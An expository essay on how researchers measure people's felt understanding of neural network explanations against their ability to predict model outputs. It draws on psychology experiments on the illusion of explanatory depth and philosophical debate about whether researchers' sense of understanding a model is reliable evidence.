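# Felt understanding and predictive success in human evaluations of neural network explanations

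## Felt understanding, predictive success and how each is scored

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Because no programmer writes the rules that the network ends up following, researchers in explainable AI build explanations, which are pictures, scores or sentences that give a person reasons for a model's output. Experimenters commonly check whether an explanation has worked in one of two ways. They can ask people how well they understand the model or the explanation. This judgment, usually given as a rating, is called felt understanding. Experimenters can also ask people to predict what the model will do on cases they have not seen. How often those predictions are right is called predictive success.

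A study of loan predictions gives a simple case of the two coming apart. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked 107 crowd workers to play private lenders on a fictional lending platform. Each participant saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Coloured shading in the cells showed how far each fact about the borrower had pushed the estimate up or down. After about four minutes with the table, participants rated their understanding of the model at 4.75 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got 2.66 right on average, where blind guessing would have earned 1.86. Answering the questions did little to their confidence: the average rating just afterwards was 4.63. It fell to 3.64 once they saw how many of their answers matched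 the model's. (The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, but experimenters test people on neural networks in the same way.)

Rong, Leemann and colleagues surveyed 97 papers with user studies for *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) and concluded that explanations tend to raise people's felt understanding but have mixed effects on their tested understanding.

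### Models and explanations

Most of these experiments use a classifier, a model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier of film reviews, for example, labels each review positive or negative.

The usual explanation is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME produces these scores by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a single input. SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the current output among the input's features. In the loan study, the starting point was a 32% risk of default, and having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heat map, typically over the pixels of an image. Each of these explanations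 covers only one output, so the user has to work out the model's general behaviour from a handful of cases.

Other researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce its behaviour. A network consists of layers of units, each a small calculation that turns the numbers it receives into one number, its activation. A unit in a vision network might have a high activation for pictures of dogs' faces and a low one for most other pictures. Researchers also look for patterns of activation spread over many units, which they call features. (In "feature attribution", the word means a part of the input.) A person can make predictions here too, for instance about which new pictures will activate a given unit.

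Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites missed payments. The explanation is plausible, because any lender would find that reason sensible, but it is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility and treat it as a matter of degree. Faithfulness is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders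 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets out the minimum condition that an explanation must be able to fail the check. One such check is to randomize the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same fails, because it does not depend on what the model learned.

### Measuring the feeling

Studies usually measure felt understanding with rating scales, but the wording varies. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked users "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Chromik and colleagues asked about the model instead, and told participants what some of the levels meant. Level 1 was for people who thought they could name the features the model had access to and what it predicted. Level 4 was for those who thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and level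 7 for those who thought they also understood the effect of individual values and how they interact. Other studies only ask whether participants agree with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm".

It matters whether the question is about the explanation or the model, because someone can follow a heat map and still have no idea what the model will do next. Users can also misread an explanation, and the studies reviewed in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) find that their interpretations can differ from what it was meant to convey. The question closest to predictive success would be how predictable people find the system, and *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) argues for measuring that directly.

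Confidence reports are finer-grained, because people rate how sure they are after each prediction. Chromik and colleagues used a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Other experimenters ask for a percentage, which can be compared directly with the percentage of correct predictions.

### Measuring the predictions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the evaluation of explanations relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". The replacements they proposed included two kinds of simulation test, which measure simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's outputs.

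In forward simulation, the person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is mistaken. If a classifier labels a glowing review negative, the right answer is "negative".

In counterfactual simulation the person sees an input together with the model's output for it, and then predicts the output for an edited version of that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had a different task in mind, in which the person says what would have to change for the model to give some other output. Hase and Bansal switched to having people predict the result of a ready-made edit, because that is easier to run at scale, and recent work such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the test their way. In one of their items, the model had rated as positive the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human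 events." The edited version read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." Users had to say whether the model would still call it positive. (It did not.)

When a language model writes its own explanation, the test needs a further rule, because different readers will draw different conclusions from the same sentences. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, told annotators to go by what the explanation implies. For example, a model is asked whether a monkey would outlive a human on average, and it explains that humans live to about 80, so a monkey would not. The annotator then reads a related question and judges whether the explanation implies an answer to it. The score, called precision, is the share of questions with an implied answer on which the model gives that answer.

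A high score on a simulation test may not show that a user understands the model if the test items are badly chosen. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of items, and a user knows the right answer to every item but nothing about the classifier. If the user always predicts that the classifier will give the right answer, 90% of those predictions will be correct. Any explanation shown beforehand would seem to have worked very well, and a user who felt they understood the model would seem to have good grounds for it. If the items were instead chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them, the same strategy would score 50%, which is no better than guessing at random between two categories.

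Hase and Bansal's main classifiers were right on about 81% of film reviews and 83% of income records, so a user who guessed the true label could have predicted the model's output about that often without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the items by model correctness, and for the edited inputs they made the model's output equally likely to change or stay the same. As a result, the test contains many more of the model's errors than a user would meet in ordinary use, and the score does not estimate how often that user would predict the model correctly in practice.

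They took two other precautions. An explanation can reveal the answer (a LIME explanation comes with a predicted output), so in the forward test they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also tested everyone before and after the explanations, because a score of 70% doesn't show that an explanation helped if the same people scored 70% without it.

### Three comparisons that are easy to mix up

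When a study measures both felt understanding and predictive success, researchers can compare them in several ways, and "people are overconfident" can refer to any of these comparisons.

Calibration is the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. People who report 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time are well calibrated. Confidence and success need to be measured in the same units, and often they are not. The loan study does not measure calibration in the strict sense, because a rating of 4.75 out of 7 does not mean that someone expects to be right 68% of the time.

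Discrimination measures whether higher confidence goes with higher success, and it can be good even if confidence is too high throughout. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination "sensitivity" and the overall level of confidence "bias", and warn that researchers often conflate the two when interpreting data.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. In group A everyone reports 80% confidence and gets 60% of predictions right. Group B has the same averages, but its members differ:

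| | Reported confidence | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, everyone | 80% | 60% |
| Group B, the surer half | 90% | 75% |
| Group B, the less sure half | 70% | 45% |

Both groups are overconfident by 20 percentage points on average, so neither is better calibrated. Everyone in group A gives the same answer when asked how sure they feel, so asking doesn't help you decide whose prediction to rely on. In group B, the answer moves your estimate of a person's accuracy from 60% to either 75% or 45%, even though everyone in the group is overconfident. To make that adjustment you need the table, which you can only get by testing people.

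Fleming and Lau describe how to measure this. Suppose each half of group B makes 100 predictions. The people who felt surer made 75 of the 120 right predictions (62.5%) and 25 of the 80 wrong ones (about 31%). A larger gap between these percentages means better discrimination. Discrimination can also be expressed as how often a randomly drawn right prediction came with higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting ties as half. This is about 66% for group B and 50% for group A, the value for a feeling that carries no information about accuracy. Fleming and Lau prefer this kind of measure to a plain correlation between confidence and accuracy, because the correlation also shifts with people's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

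The arithmetic is the same for a group of people and for one person's successive predictions, but it measures different things. A person might know very well which of their own predictions are shaky, even if people who rate their understanding highly do no better overall than people who rate it low. And if someone predicts at chance, their right answers are luck, so their confidence can't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

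*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both calibration-like gaps and discrimination. In its experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, using heat maps meant to show which stretch of each curve determined the classification. When the highlighted stretch overlapped only 55% with the real one, participants got 52.5% of predictions right, against 50% for guessing, but 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Their ratings were mostly unrelated to their accuracy, which is unsurprising because their accuracy was so close to chance. With fully correct heat maps, average accuracy rose to 69%, and ratings and accuracy were weakly to moderately correlated (.28 to .43). At 85% overlap, some people still predicted well and others did not, but most of the correlations were already close to zero. Chance-level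 performance therefore cannot fully explain why ratings fail to discriminate.

The remaining comparison is between ratings before and after a test. The best-known example in psychology is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people rate their understanding of something lower after having to explain it. A drop means that people take back part of what they claimed. It does not measure discrimination, because if everyone's rating falls by one point, those who felt surest before still feel surest. Unchanged ratings do not prove good judgment either. In the loan study, participants kept their ratings the same until they saw their results.

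### What a researcher's report is evidence of

The people in these experiments were mostly crowd workers and students, and the models were small or simulated. Some researchers who work on large language models also say that they partly understand how a particular model works, which raises the question of what these self-reports are evidence of.

One view is that a researcher's feeling of understanding a model is mainly evidence about the researcher. The feeling comes too easily, and other people should discount it until the researcher's account passes tests on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in forming the account. A second view is that researchers differ from crowd workers because they have spent a long time guessing wrong about the model and running experiments on it, so their sense of understanding is informative even if they overestimate how much they understand. The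 third view is that predictive success is the wrong measure, because predicting a model and understanding it are different achievements.

Baer and colleagues' lay participants are a small example of that last point. When shown fully correct heat maps, 23 people predicted the simulated AI correctly at least 80% of the time. Asked what pattern it used, 12 of them named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known more than they wrote down, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe.

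## The case that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide

People who distrust the feeling of understanding usually start from an account of understanding itself. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats it as an ability. Someone who understands a thing knows how some facts about it depend on others, and can therefore correctly infer what would have happened if a part had been different, or what will happen if somebody changes it now.

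A person can demonstrate this ability by controlling the thing, as a mechanic does when she repairs an engine, or by predicting what it will do. Ylikoski says scientists must also be able to explain it, because science needs explicit knowledge. Understanding comes in degrees, so a mechanic who can repair more kinds of failure understands the engine better, other things being equal. Predictive success is therefore one of several criteria for understanding, and Ylikoski does not equate the two.

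The feeling of understanding is separate from the ability to answer what-if questions. Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, treats the feeling as a signal that gives people the confidence to try things and indicates when to stop looking for more information. A stopping signal is useful because a complete understanding of almost anything would take far too long to acquire. But it only has to come on when a person knows enough to get by, so it may well come on long before they could answer difficult what-if questions.

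None of this shows that the feeling of understanding usually misleads. As Ylikoski points out, people can also understand something without feeling that they do. The case against relying on the feeling requires evidence that people mostly overestimate their understanding. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Keil ran at Yale with Leonid Rozenblit.

### Rozenblit and Keil's experiments

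Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood ordinary devices and then made them explain a few. Ylikoski describes the procedure, as do Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. It went as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
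2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with a causal chain connecting the steps, and then gave a new rating.
4. They answered a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and rated themselves again.
5. They read a short but thorough explanation by an expert and gave a final rating in the light of it.

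For the later ratings, participants were supposed to judge the knowledge they had started with, without counting anything they had learned from the expert's account.

Ratings fell across several studies, and Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite a calculation, based on Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies, that puts the average fall at a moderate 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen first rating would be higher than a randomly chosen later one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An experimenter would need about 64 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

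Rozenblit and Keil also tried warning people that a test was coming. Participants' ratings still fell, though by less, so carelessness about the first rating can't be the whole explanation.

They then ran similar experiments on other kinds of knowledge. Participants rated how well they knew facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of films), and rated themselves again after having to produce what they knew. According to the summary in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories than for devices.

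If people were just boastful, or always gave a lower number when asked a second time, their ratings for capitals and recipes should have fallen as far as their ratings for explanatory knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people have particular trouble judging their explanatory knowledge, the kind someone claims when they say they understand how a neural network works.

Children show the same pattern. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran two studies with 48 children each, from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders lowered their ratings of how well they understood mechanical devices after trying to explain them, but showed no such illusion for procedures. The method can miss the illusion, because ratings fall only when people recognize that their explanations fell short. A young child who overrates her understanding,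 explains the device badly and doesn't notice will give the same high rating twice, and the experimenter will record no illusion.

### Four proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons why people might overrate explanatory knowledge in particular.

**People mistake what they can see in an object for what they already know about it.** When you look at a bicycle, you can follow the chain from the pedals to the back wheel and easily assume you already knew the arrangement. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites a study by Rebecca Lawson in which most people could not accurately draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. Rozenblit and Keil found that people's first ratings of their own understanding were higher for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. That fits the proposal, but such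 devices also tend to have fewer parts overall, so people may understand them better.

**People mistake a grasp of the top level for a grasp of the mechanism.** A driver knows that the brakes stop the car, and she may also know that they include brake lines and pads, each with its own function and smaller parts. Understanding one level is satisfying and can give her the impression that she understands the levels below it. A researcher who finds that a unit in a vision network responds to dogs' faces could likewise think she understands the mechanism, even if she has no idea how the earlier layers produce that response.

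Explanations have no clear finishing point. If someone asks you for the capital of Peru, you can say "Lima" and be done, but an explanation of a zipper could stop at the slider pushing the teeth together or go on to the slider's shape and why the teeth hold under tension. People who don't know what a complete explanation looks like can't easily check their own against it.

**People rarely have to give explanations.** Most adults flush a toilet every day but go years without explaining how one works. They have few past successes and failures by which to judge how well they can explain it, whereas they have often tried to recall a name or follow a recipe and found out whether they could.

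These causes are proposals, and the fall in ratings would remain even if some of them were wrong. Other experiments have found that people's sense of their own competence is also affected by things that have little to do with how competent they are. Zemla and Corral describe one in which people rated their understanding of neuroscience higher when the material included images of brain activity than when it presented the same information as a bar graph. In another, people who had watched a video of a pilot landing a plane felt more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

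Results like these count more against the feeling of understanding as a guide than a uniform tendency to overrate would. You could correct for a uniform tendency by subtracting the same amount from everyone's rating. But if a picture raises one person's rating without adding to what they know, you can't tell from the rating whether they understand more than someone who saw the bar graph.

### Extending the argument to scientists

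According to Ylikoski, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argued that scientists' sense of understanding has no worth as evidence because it often reflects a general human bias towards overconfidence, and that philosophers should give up the notion of understanding.

Ylikoski shares some of Trout's suspicion but doubts his argument. He objects that Trout cited no studies of explanation, and that other psychologists had criticized the theory and methods behind the research on general overconfidence. If the critics are right, Trout loses his main premise. Keil's experiments do not depend on that premise, because they concern a specific error in people who judge other kinds of knowledge fairly well.

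Trout's conclusion also needs more than overconfidence. The feeling would be worthless as evidence only if it lacked discrimination too, meaning that the scientists who felt surest understood no more than the rest.

Ylikoski's own thesis is that the illusion of depth is possible, and indeed common, in science. He gives four reasons to suspect this:

- Scientists have the same cognitive mechanisms as everybody else. Their instruments, standards of evidence and institutions are different, but most of these have little to do with assessing explanations.
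- The scientific community pays little attention to explanations as such. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods and none for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Students get no formal training in giving explanations or judging them.
- Scientists at the edge of knowledge have no expert answer to check against. Keil's participants eventually read a correct account of the zipper. A scientist with a new explanation has nothing comparable, and colleagues may not even agree on what would make the explanation correct.
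- Scientific knowledge is spread over many people. A scientist who asks how well her field understands something has to assess colleagues whose work she can't fully follow. Her own sense of understanding gives her no access to what they know, so she falls back on indirect signs such as their reputation.

If Ylikoski is right about the last two, scientists are in a worse position than the people in Keil's experiments. But he offers all four as empirical hypotheses and reports no experiment on scientists. Keil and his colleagues had also avoided discussing scientific inquiry in their studies of lay people. Keil later came closer to Ylikoski's view. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes that, on some recent views, formal scientists "may not be so different". Keil still thinks science works, and credits its success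 to the way scientists learn to use understanding outside their own heads. On this view, a field can make progress while its individual members overrate their own understanding.

The hypotheses are not equally convincing for researchers who study neural networks. Ylikoski's point about benchmarks applies to these researchers, because they have no expert account of a large model to compare their own with. But unlike many other scientists, they can often test a what-if inference by running the model on a new input. How much the missing benchmark matters therefore depends on how often they run such tests and whether they choose inputs that could prove them wrong. Rarity of explanation is also a less likely cause of error in people who regularly write papers and give talks, though Ylikoski would presumably reply that an audience can hear an explanation without testing it.

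Psychologists have made similar claims about their own profession. The article *The Flatland Fallacy* attributes psychologists' preference for low-dimensional explanations partly to a "folk understanding bias", in which a simple explanation makes people feel that they understand something complicated. This claim too is extrapolated from experiments on feelings of knowing in general, rather than based on measurements of how well psychologists judge their own theories.

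One objection is that these arguments make illusions too easy to find. Every explanation leaves something out, so on a loose enough definition every scientist has an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, answers that scientists with a falsificationist attitude, who treat explanations as open to refutation, become aware of these limits. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they see the data. The objection seems right to me about definitions, because an incomplete explanation is an illusion only if somebody thinks it is more complete than it is. Heck's remedies are still close to what critics of relying on the feeling of understanding ask for, since they make scientists state in advance what would count against an explanation.

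Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extended the worry to scientists, arguing that AI tools can lead them to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Research on lay people provides some support for this. Zemla and Corral cite studies in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after hearing that scientists understood it, or when they had access to the internet. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, expect such illusions to grow as outside information becomes easier to get. Messeri and Crockett's argument concerns scientists who use AI to study something else, such as a biologist who overrates her understanding of proteins because an AI tool predicted their structure. It applies only by analogy to researchers who study the AI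 model itself.

### What makes the ratings fall

In three experiments, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for instance, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The usual reading of Rozenblit and Keil's result is that people lower their rating for zippers because trying to explain one reveals gaps in what they know about zippers. That reading doesn't predict the lower ratings for snow, since trying to explain a zipper doesn't reveal gaps in what people know about snow.

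Meyers and colleagues attribute the fall in ratings to the attempt at explaining, rather than to a tendency to give lower numbers the second time. They can do so because two of their three experiments included a control group that explained nothing, where such a tendency should also have appeared. The third experiment had no control group, so it can't rule out that tendency by itself.

The control doesn't show what the attempt to explain changed. Failing to explain a zipper might make people feel less knowledgeable in general, or it might teach them how demanding the scale is, so they rate every item more strictly. Either way, someone who does understand how snow forms could lower their rating after failing with the zipper. Their second rating would then be less accurate than their first, although the usual interpretation is that the drop corrects an illusion.

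*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tries to separate two reasons people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something. Across six preregistered experiments, participants lowered their ratings for the item they had explained and for items they had not. A further analysis used ChatGPT to grade the quality of the explanations. For explained items, people whose first rating was furthest above the quality of their explanation tended to lower their rating most. There was no such relationship for unexplained items. The thesis therefore proposes that a failed explanation exposes gaps in people's knowledge of that item and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

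This still supports part of the usual interpretation, but I would be cautious about the correlation because both quantities depend on the first rating. One is the first rating minus the second, and the other compares the first rating with the quality of the explanation. People who happen to give a high first rating will tend to score high on both, so the arithmetic alone could produce some correlation.

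The Waterloo thesis also complicates the contrast between explanations and other knowledge. Contrary to the earlier findings, participants showed the illusion for the plots of familiar films, though again not for common procedures. When common procedures appeared in the same experiment as the other items, the illusion disappeared altogether. If the fall in ratings measured only how much people had overrated their understanding of a zipper, adding a few procedures to the list should not have eliminated it. The size of the fall evidently depends on what else people are judging.

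### Different questions, different ratings

Zemla and Corral also suggest that when people first rate their understanding, they may be rating how well they can use a device, not how well they know its mechanism. "How does this work?" can be a request for the mechanism, but someone holding a new Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know which button to press. Someone who can use a stapler well might give a high rating for that reason.

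In their first experiment, 329 undergraduates rated how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw a picture of each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with the bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 with the whole device and 4.22 with the parts exposed. Ratings were higher with the whole device for 40 of the 41 devices, and almost the same in both conditions for the other, a spray bottle.

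Participants in this experiment did not have to explain anything or find out that they had failed, yet the gap of 1.15 points is about 0.63 standard deviations of the ratings, compared with 0.49 for the illusion in Rozenblit and Keil's studies. The comparison is rough because the two calculations may use different kinds of spread. A second experiment used true-or-false questions without feedback instead of pictures. People who answered questions about mechanisms then rated their understanding of devices lower than people who answered questions about functions did.

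The first experiment also counts against one of the four proposed causes, that people mistake visible parts for knowledge in their heads. If they do, showing them the parts should have raised their ratings, but it lowered them. This doesn't refute the proposal, because a photograph of a dismantled stapler shows the parts without showing how they fit together. The photograph may remind people of what they don't know, whereas people looking at a bicycle can see how its parts fit together.

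Confusion about which kind of understanding to rate probably explains only part of Rozenblit and Keil's results. Their participants saw an example of a mechanistic explanation before rating anything, so they had been told which kind the scale was about. The illusion also appeared for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates and which have no function to confuse with a mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil thought such confusion was a small factor for devices. Zemla and Corral add that participants who have seen the example and still think about function are making a mistake about their own knowledge, the kind of mistake that critics of the feeling of understanding say people make.

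Other studies suggest that small changes to a question or its instructions can make people rate their understanding more modestly. Zemla and Corral report an experiment in which Adam Alter and colleagues asked people how well they understood how the *parts* of a pen enable it to work. People gave lower initial ratings than when asked simply how a pen works, and their ratings then fell less. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an intervention that asks people to reflect on whether they could explain an object "in a step-by-step, causally connected manner". This reduced overconfidence without a written explanation, but it worked less well when the instructions left out those words or when the object was simpler. The researchers interpreted the instruction as prompting a quick assessment of the object's complexity.

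So at least some of the overrating comes from people answering quickly and thinking about the wrong thing. When experimenters ask users whether they understand a neural network, the wording alone could therefore move the average rating by a point or so without changing what anyone knows. A high rating given in a hurry is also weaker evidence of understanding than the same rating from someone who has considered what they would have to explain.

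### Memory and mental effort

If quick answers are the problem, distracted people should overrate their understanding more. Gaviria and Corredor tested a version of this with 262 college students and analysed data from 255 of them. The students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, explained them and rated their understanding again. During the first ratings, some students worked under time pressure while holding a more demanding pattern of dots and set of syllables in memory than the others did.

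Gaviria and Corredor also varied how socially desirable it was to know about each event. In earlier work they had found a larger illusion for topics that people felt they ought to be able to explain. They expected to find this again, and more strongly in students under a heavy mental load.

Neither factor had a direct effect on the size of the illusion. In exploratory analyses, however, students under a heavy load did worse on the memory tasks, and students who did worse on those tasks showed a larger illusion. Students who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking showed a smaller illusion, which agrees with an earlier study of people's understanding of commercial products.

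The null result for mental load deserves more weight than the exploratory finding because Gaviria and Corredor assigned the load but not memory performance. Students who did badly on the memory task may have been tired or uninterested, which might also have made them rate their understanding carelessly. The study does suggest that some people judge their own understanding better than others do, but it can't show whether researchers are among the better judges. A degree apparently doesn't prevent overconfidence, since one study that Gaviria and Corredor cite found that graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field.

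### Falling ratings and wrong predictions

None of this research shows how the illusion of explanatory depth relates to people's ability to predict what something will do. When a participant's rating of her own understanding drops from 5 to 3, we don't learn how many what-if questions she would have answered correctly before or after.

How well people feel they understand something can easily differ from how well they predict it. A cyclist who can't draw the path of the chain may still know exactly what will happen if it falls off. Zemla and Corral similarly argue that a partial understanding is often enough to ride a bicycle, to work out that a loose chain is why it won't go, or to look up how to mend it. Such a cyclist would lower her rating of her own understanding after a failed explanation but still make good predictions about bicycles. Someone else might give a fluent but wrong explanation,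 keep their high rating, and predict badly.

Rozenblit and Keil's diagnostic questions come closer to a test of prediction, because participants needed to know the mechanism to answer them. But Rozenblit and Keil measured the illusion by the fall in participants' ratings of their own understanding, not by their scores on these questions. Mills and Keil had adults rate the children's explanations, which gives an outside check on quality but doesn't measure how many correct predictions the children could make about new cases.

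To find out whether people who feel they understand a model can predict its outputs, experimenters have to measure felt understanding and predictive accuracy in the same people, as Chromik and colleagues did with the loan model.

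## The case that a researcher's sense of understanding carries information

Defenders of the feeling of understanding can accept Keil's account of it as a stopping signal. Such a signal is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it accompanies good explanations more often than bad ones. They disagree with Trout about how well the feeling distinguishes the two, and under what conditions.

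The psychologist Alison Gopnik gave the feeling a larger role, comparing it to orgasm in a chapter from 2000. According to the summary in *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022), orgasm motivates behaviour that supports reproduction, and a satisfying explanation motivates people to go on learning about the causal structure of the world. *Explanations as orgasms*, a blog post about the chapter, describes a "hmm" of curiosity that starts the search for an explanation and an "aha" that comes with finding one. On this theory, the explanation doesn't have to be correct every time for the feeling to be useful, just as orgasm can support reproduction even though most sex does not lead to a child. Someone who enjoys many explanations, some of them wrong, may still learn more over the years than someone who never wonders about anything.

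Liquin and Lombrozo tested whether people find explanations most satisfying when they learn something useful from them, or whether satisfaction just keeps people looking for explanations of any quality. Across five studies, people rated how satisfying they found answers to real questions, such as why some stars explode. They were more satisfied with answers they thought had taught them more. Three of the studies also tested what people had learned, with multiple-choice or recall questions, and the link between satisfaction and the test results was tenuous.

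The studies also cast some doubt on the idea that the feeling makes people stop asking questions. People who found an answer more satisfying were no less curious about the original question, and they tended to be more curious about questions related to the answer. That curiosity may help a researcher, because a follow-up question can expose a mistake in the first answer. However, the participants were judging answers that somebody else had written. A researcher who explains a network herself and runs experiments on it has more evidence to judge by, and the studies did not measure how well her satisfaction would match what she had learned.

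### Understanding as a skill

In *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt replied to Trout, who had called understanding irrelevant to the pursuit of truth and possibly dangerous to it. De Regt answered that understanding matters to that pursuit, but he did not mean a feeling. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, he says that a theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully, and that they understand phenomena by basing their explanations on intelligible theories.

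One sign of intelligibility he has proposed is that scientists can see roughly what a theory implies without an exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can tell that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder. Intelligibility also depends on the scientists and their training, which is why *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009) calls the account "contextual". Lord Kelvin thought that physicists understood a subject only if they could make a mechanical model of it, a standard they had to give up when quantum theory arrived.

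De Regt's reply defends understanding against Trout's argument, but it offers much less support for the feeling of understanding. In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, he treats understanding as an ability, as Ylikoski does, but defines it as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. A researcher's feeling of understanding is evidence only to the extent that she can tell whether she has this ability. She may be better able to tell than Keil's participants were, because she may have applied her theory to many cases and seen the results.

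De Regt also doesn't require the theory to be true. A reviewer of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, finds it unclear how his view differs from an empiricist one in which explanations add to knowledge only by helping to fit the observed facts, and anything else they offer is practical or psychological. If the two views are the same, being able to predict a network is still useful, but a researcher could be skilled at using an account that is wrong about what happens inside the network.

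### When the feeling is reliable

Trout's evidence included famous mistakes. Alchemists presumably felt they understood metals, and the ancient physician Galen felt sure that black bile caused melancholy. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, replied that these cases don't show that the feeling is unreliable in general, just as cataracts don't show that human eyesight is unreliable. One person's sense of understanding can also be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. Ptolemy was wrong about the sun, but he was presumably right many times about why a fire wouldn't catch or a horse was limping.

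Grimm also cites experiments in which people identified causes well. Gopnik and her colleagues showed children a machine that lit up and played music when certain objects, called blickets, went into it. Children as young as two could work out which objects were blickets. Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked adults to work out which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds. The adults did quite well just by watching, and much better when they could change an alien's thoughts and see what happened to the others.

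Grimm calls the sense of understanding "conditionally reliable", meaning that its reliability depends on the quality of a person's data, background beliefs and intellectual habits. He notes that the children and the adults had few prior beliefs about blickets or alien mind-reading, so false beliefs could not mislead them. In most inquiries people do have prior beliefs, and false ones can mislead them.

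Two of his examples show how it can fail. In one, Lisa follows 100 people who take a new cold remedy, sees them all recover within a week and concludes that the remedy cured them. Colds usually clear up in that time anyway, as she would have found if she had also followed people who took nothing. In the other, a theist and an atheist hear about a careful experiment in which patients recovered when distant nuns prayed for them. The theist takes the result as evidence that prayer works, while the atheist concludes that something was wrong with the study. They can disagree in this way even if neither is careless. Whichever of them is wrong about God will misjudge many other cases in the same way, and will feel no less sure about them.

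Researchers who study neural networks do well on the first of Grimm's conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can run a network on new inputs, repeat any experiment exactly, and change any part of the network at any point. They are in the same position as the adults who could change the aliens' thoughts, although a language model with billions of weights is far larger than a puzzle about three aliens.

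Researchers' background beliefs are less secure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify one that all of mechanistic interpretability depends on, which they call a conjecture: that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new inputs. If it is false for some network, a researcher could collect excellent data, work carefully, and still feel that she understood a mechanism that isn't there.

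### Structure that chance would not produce

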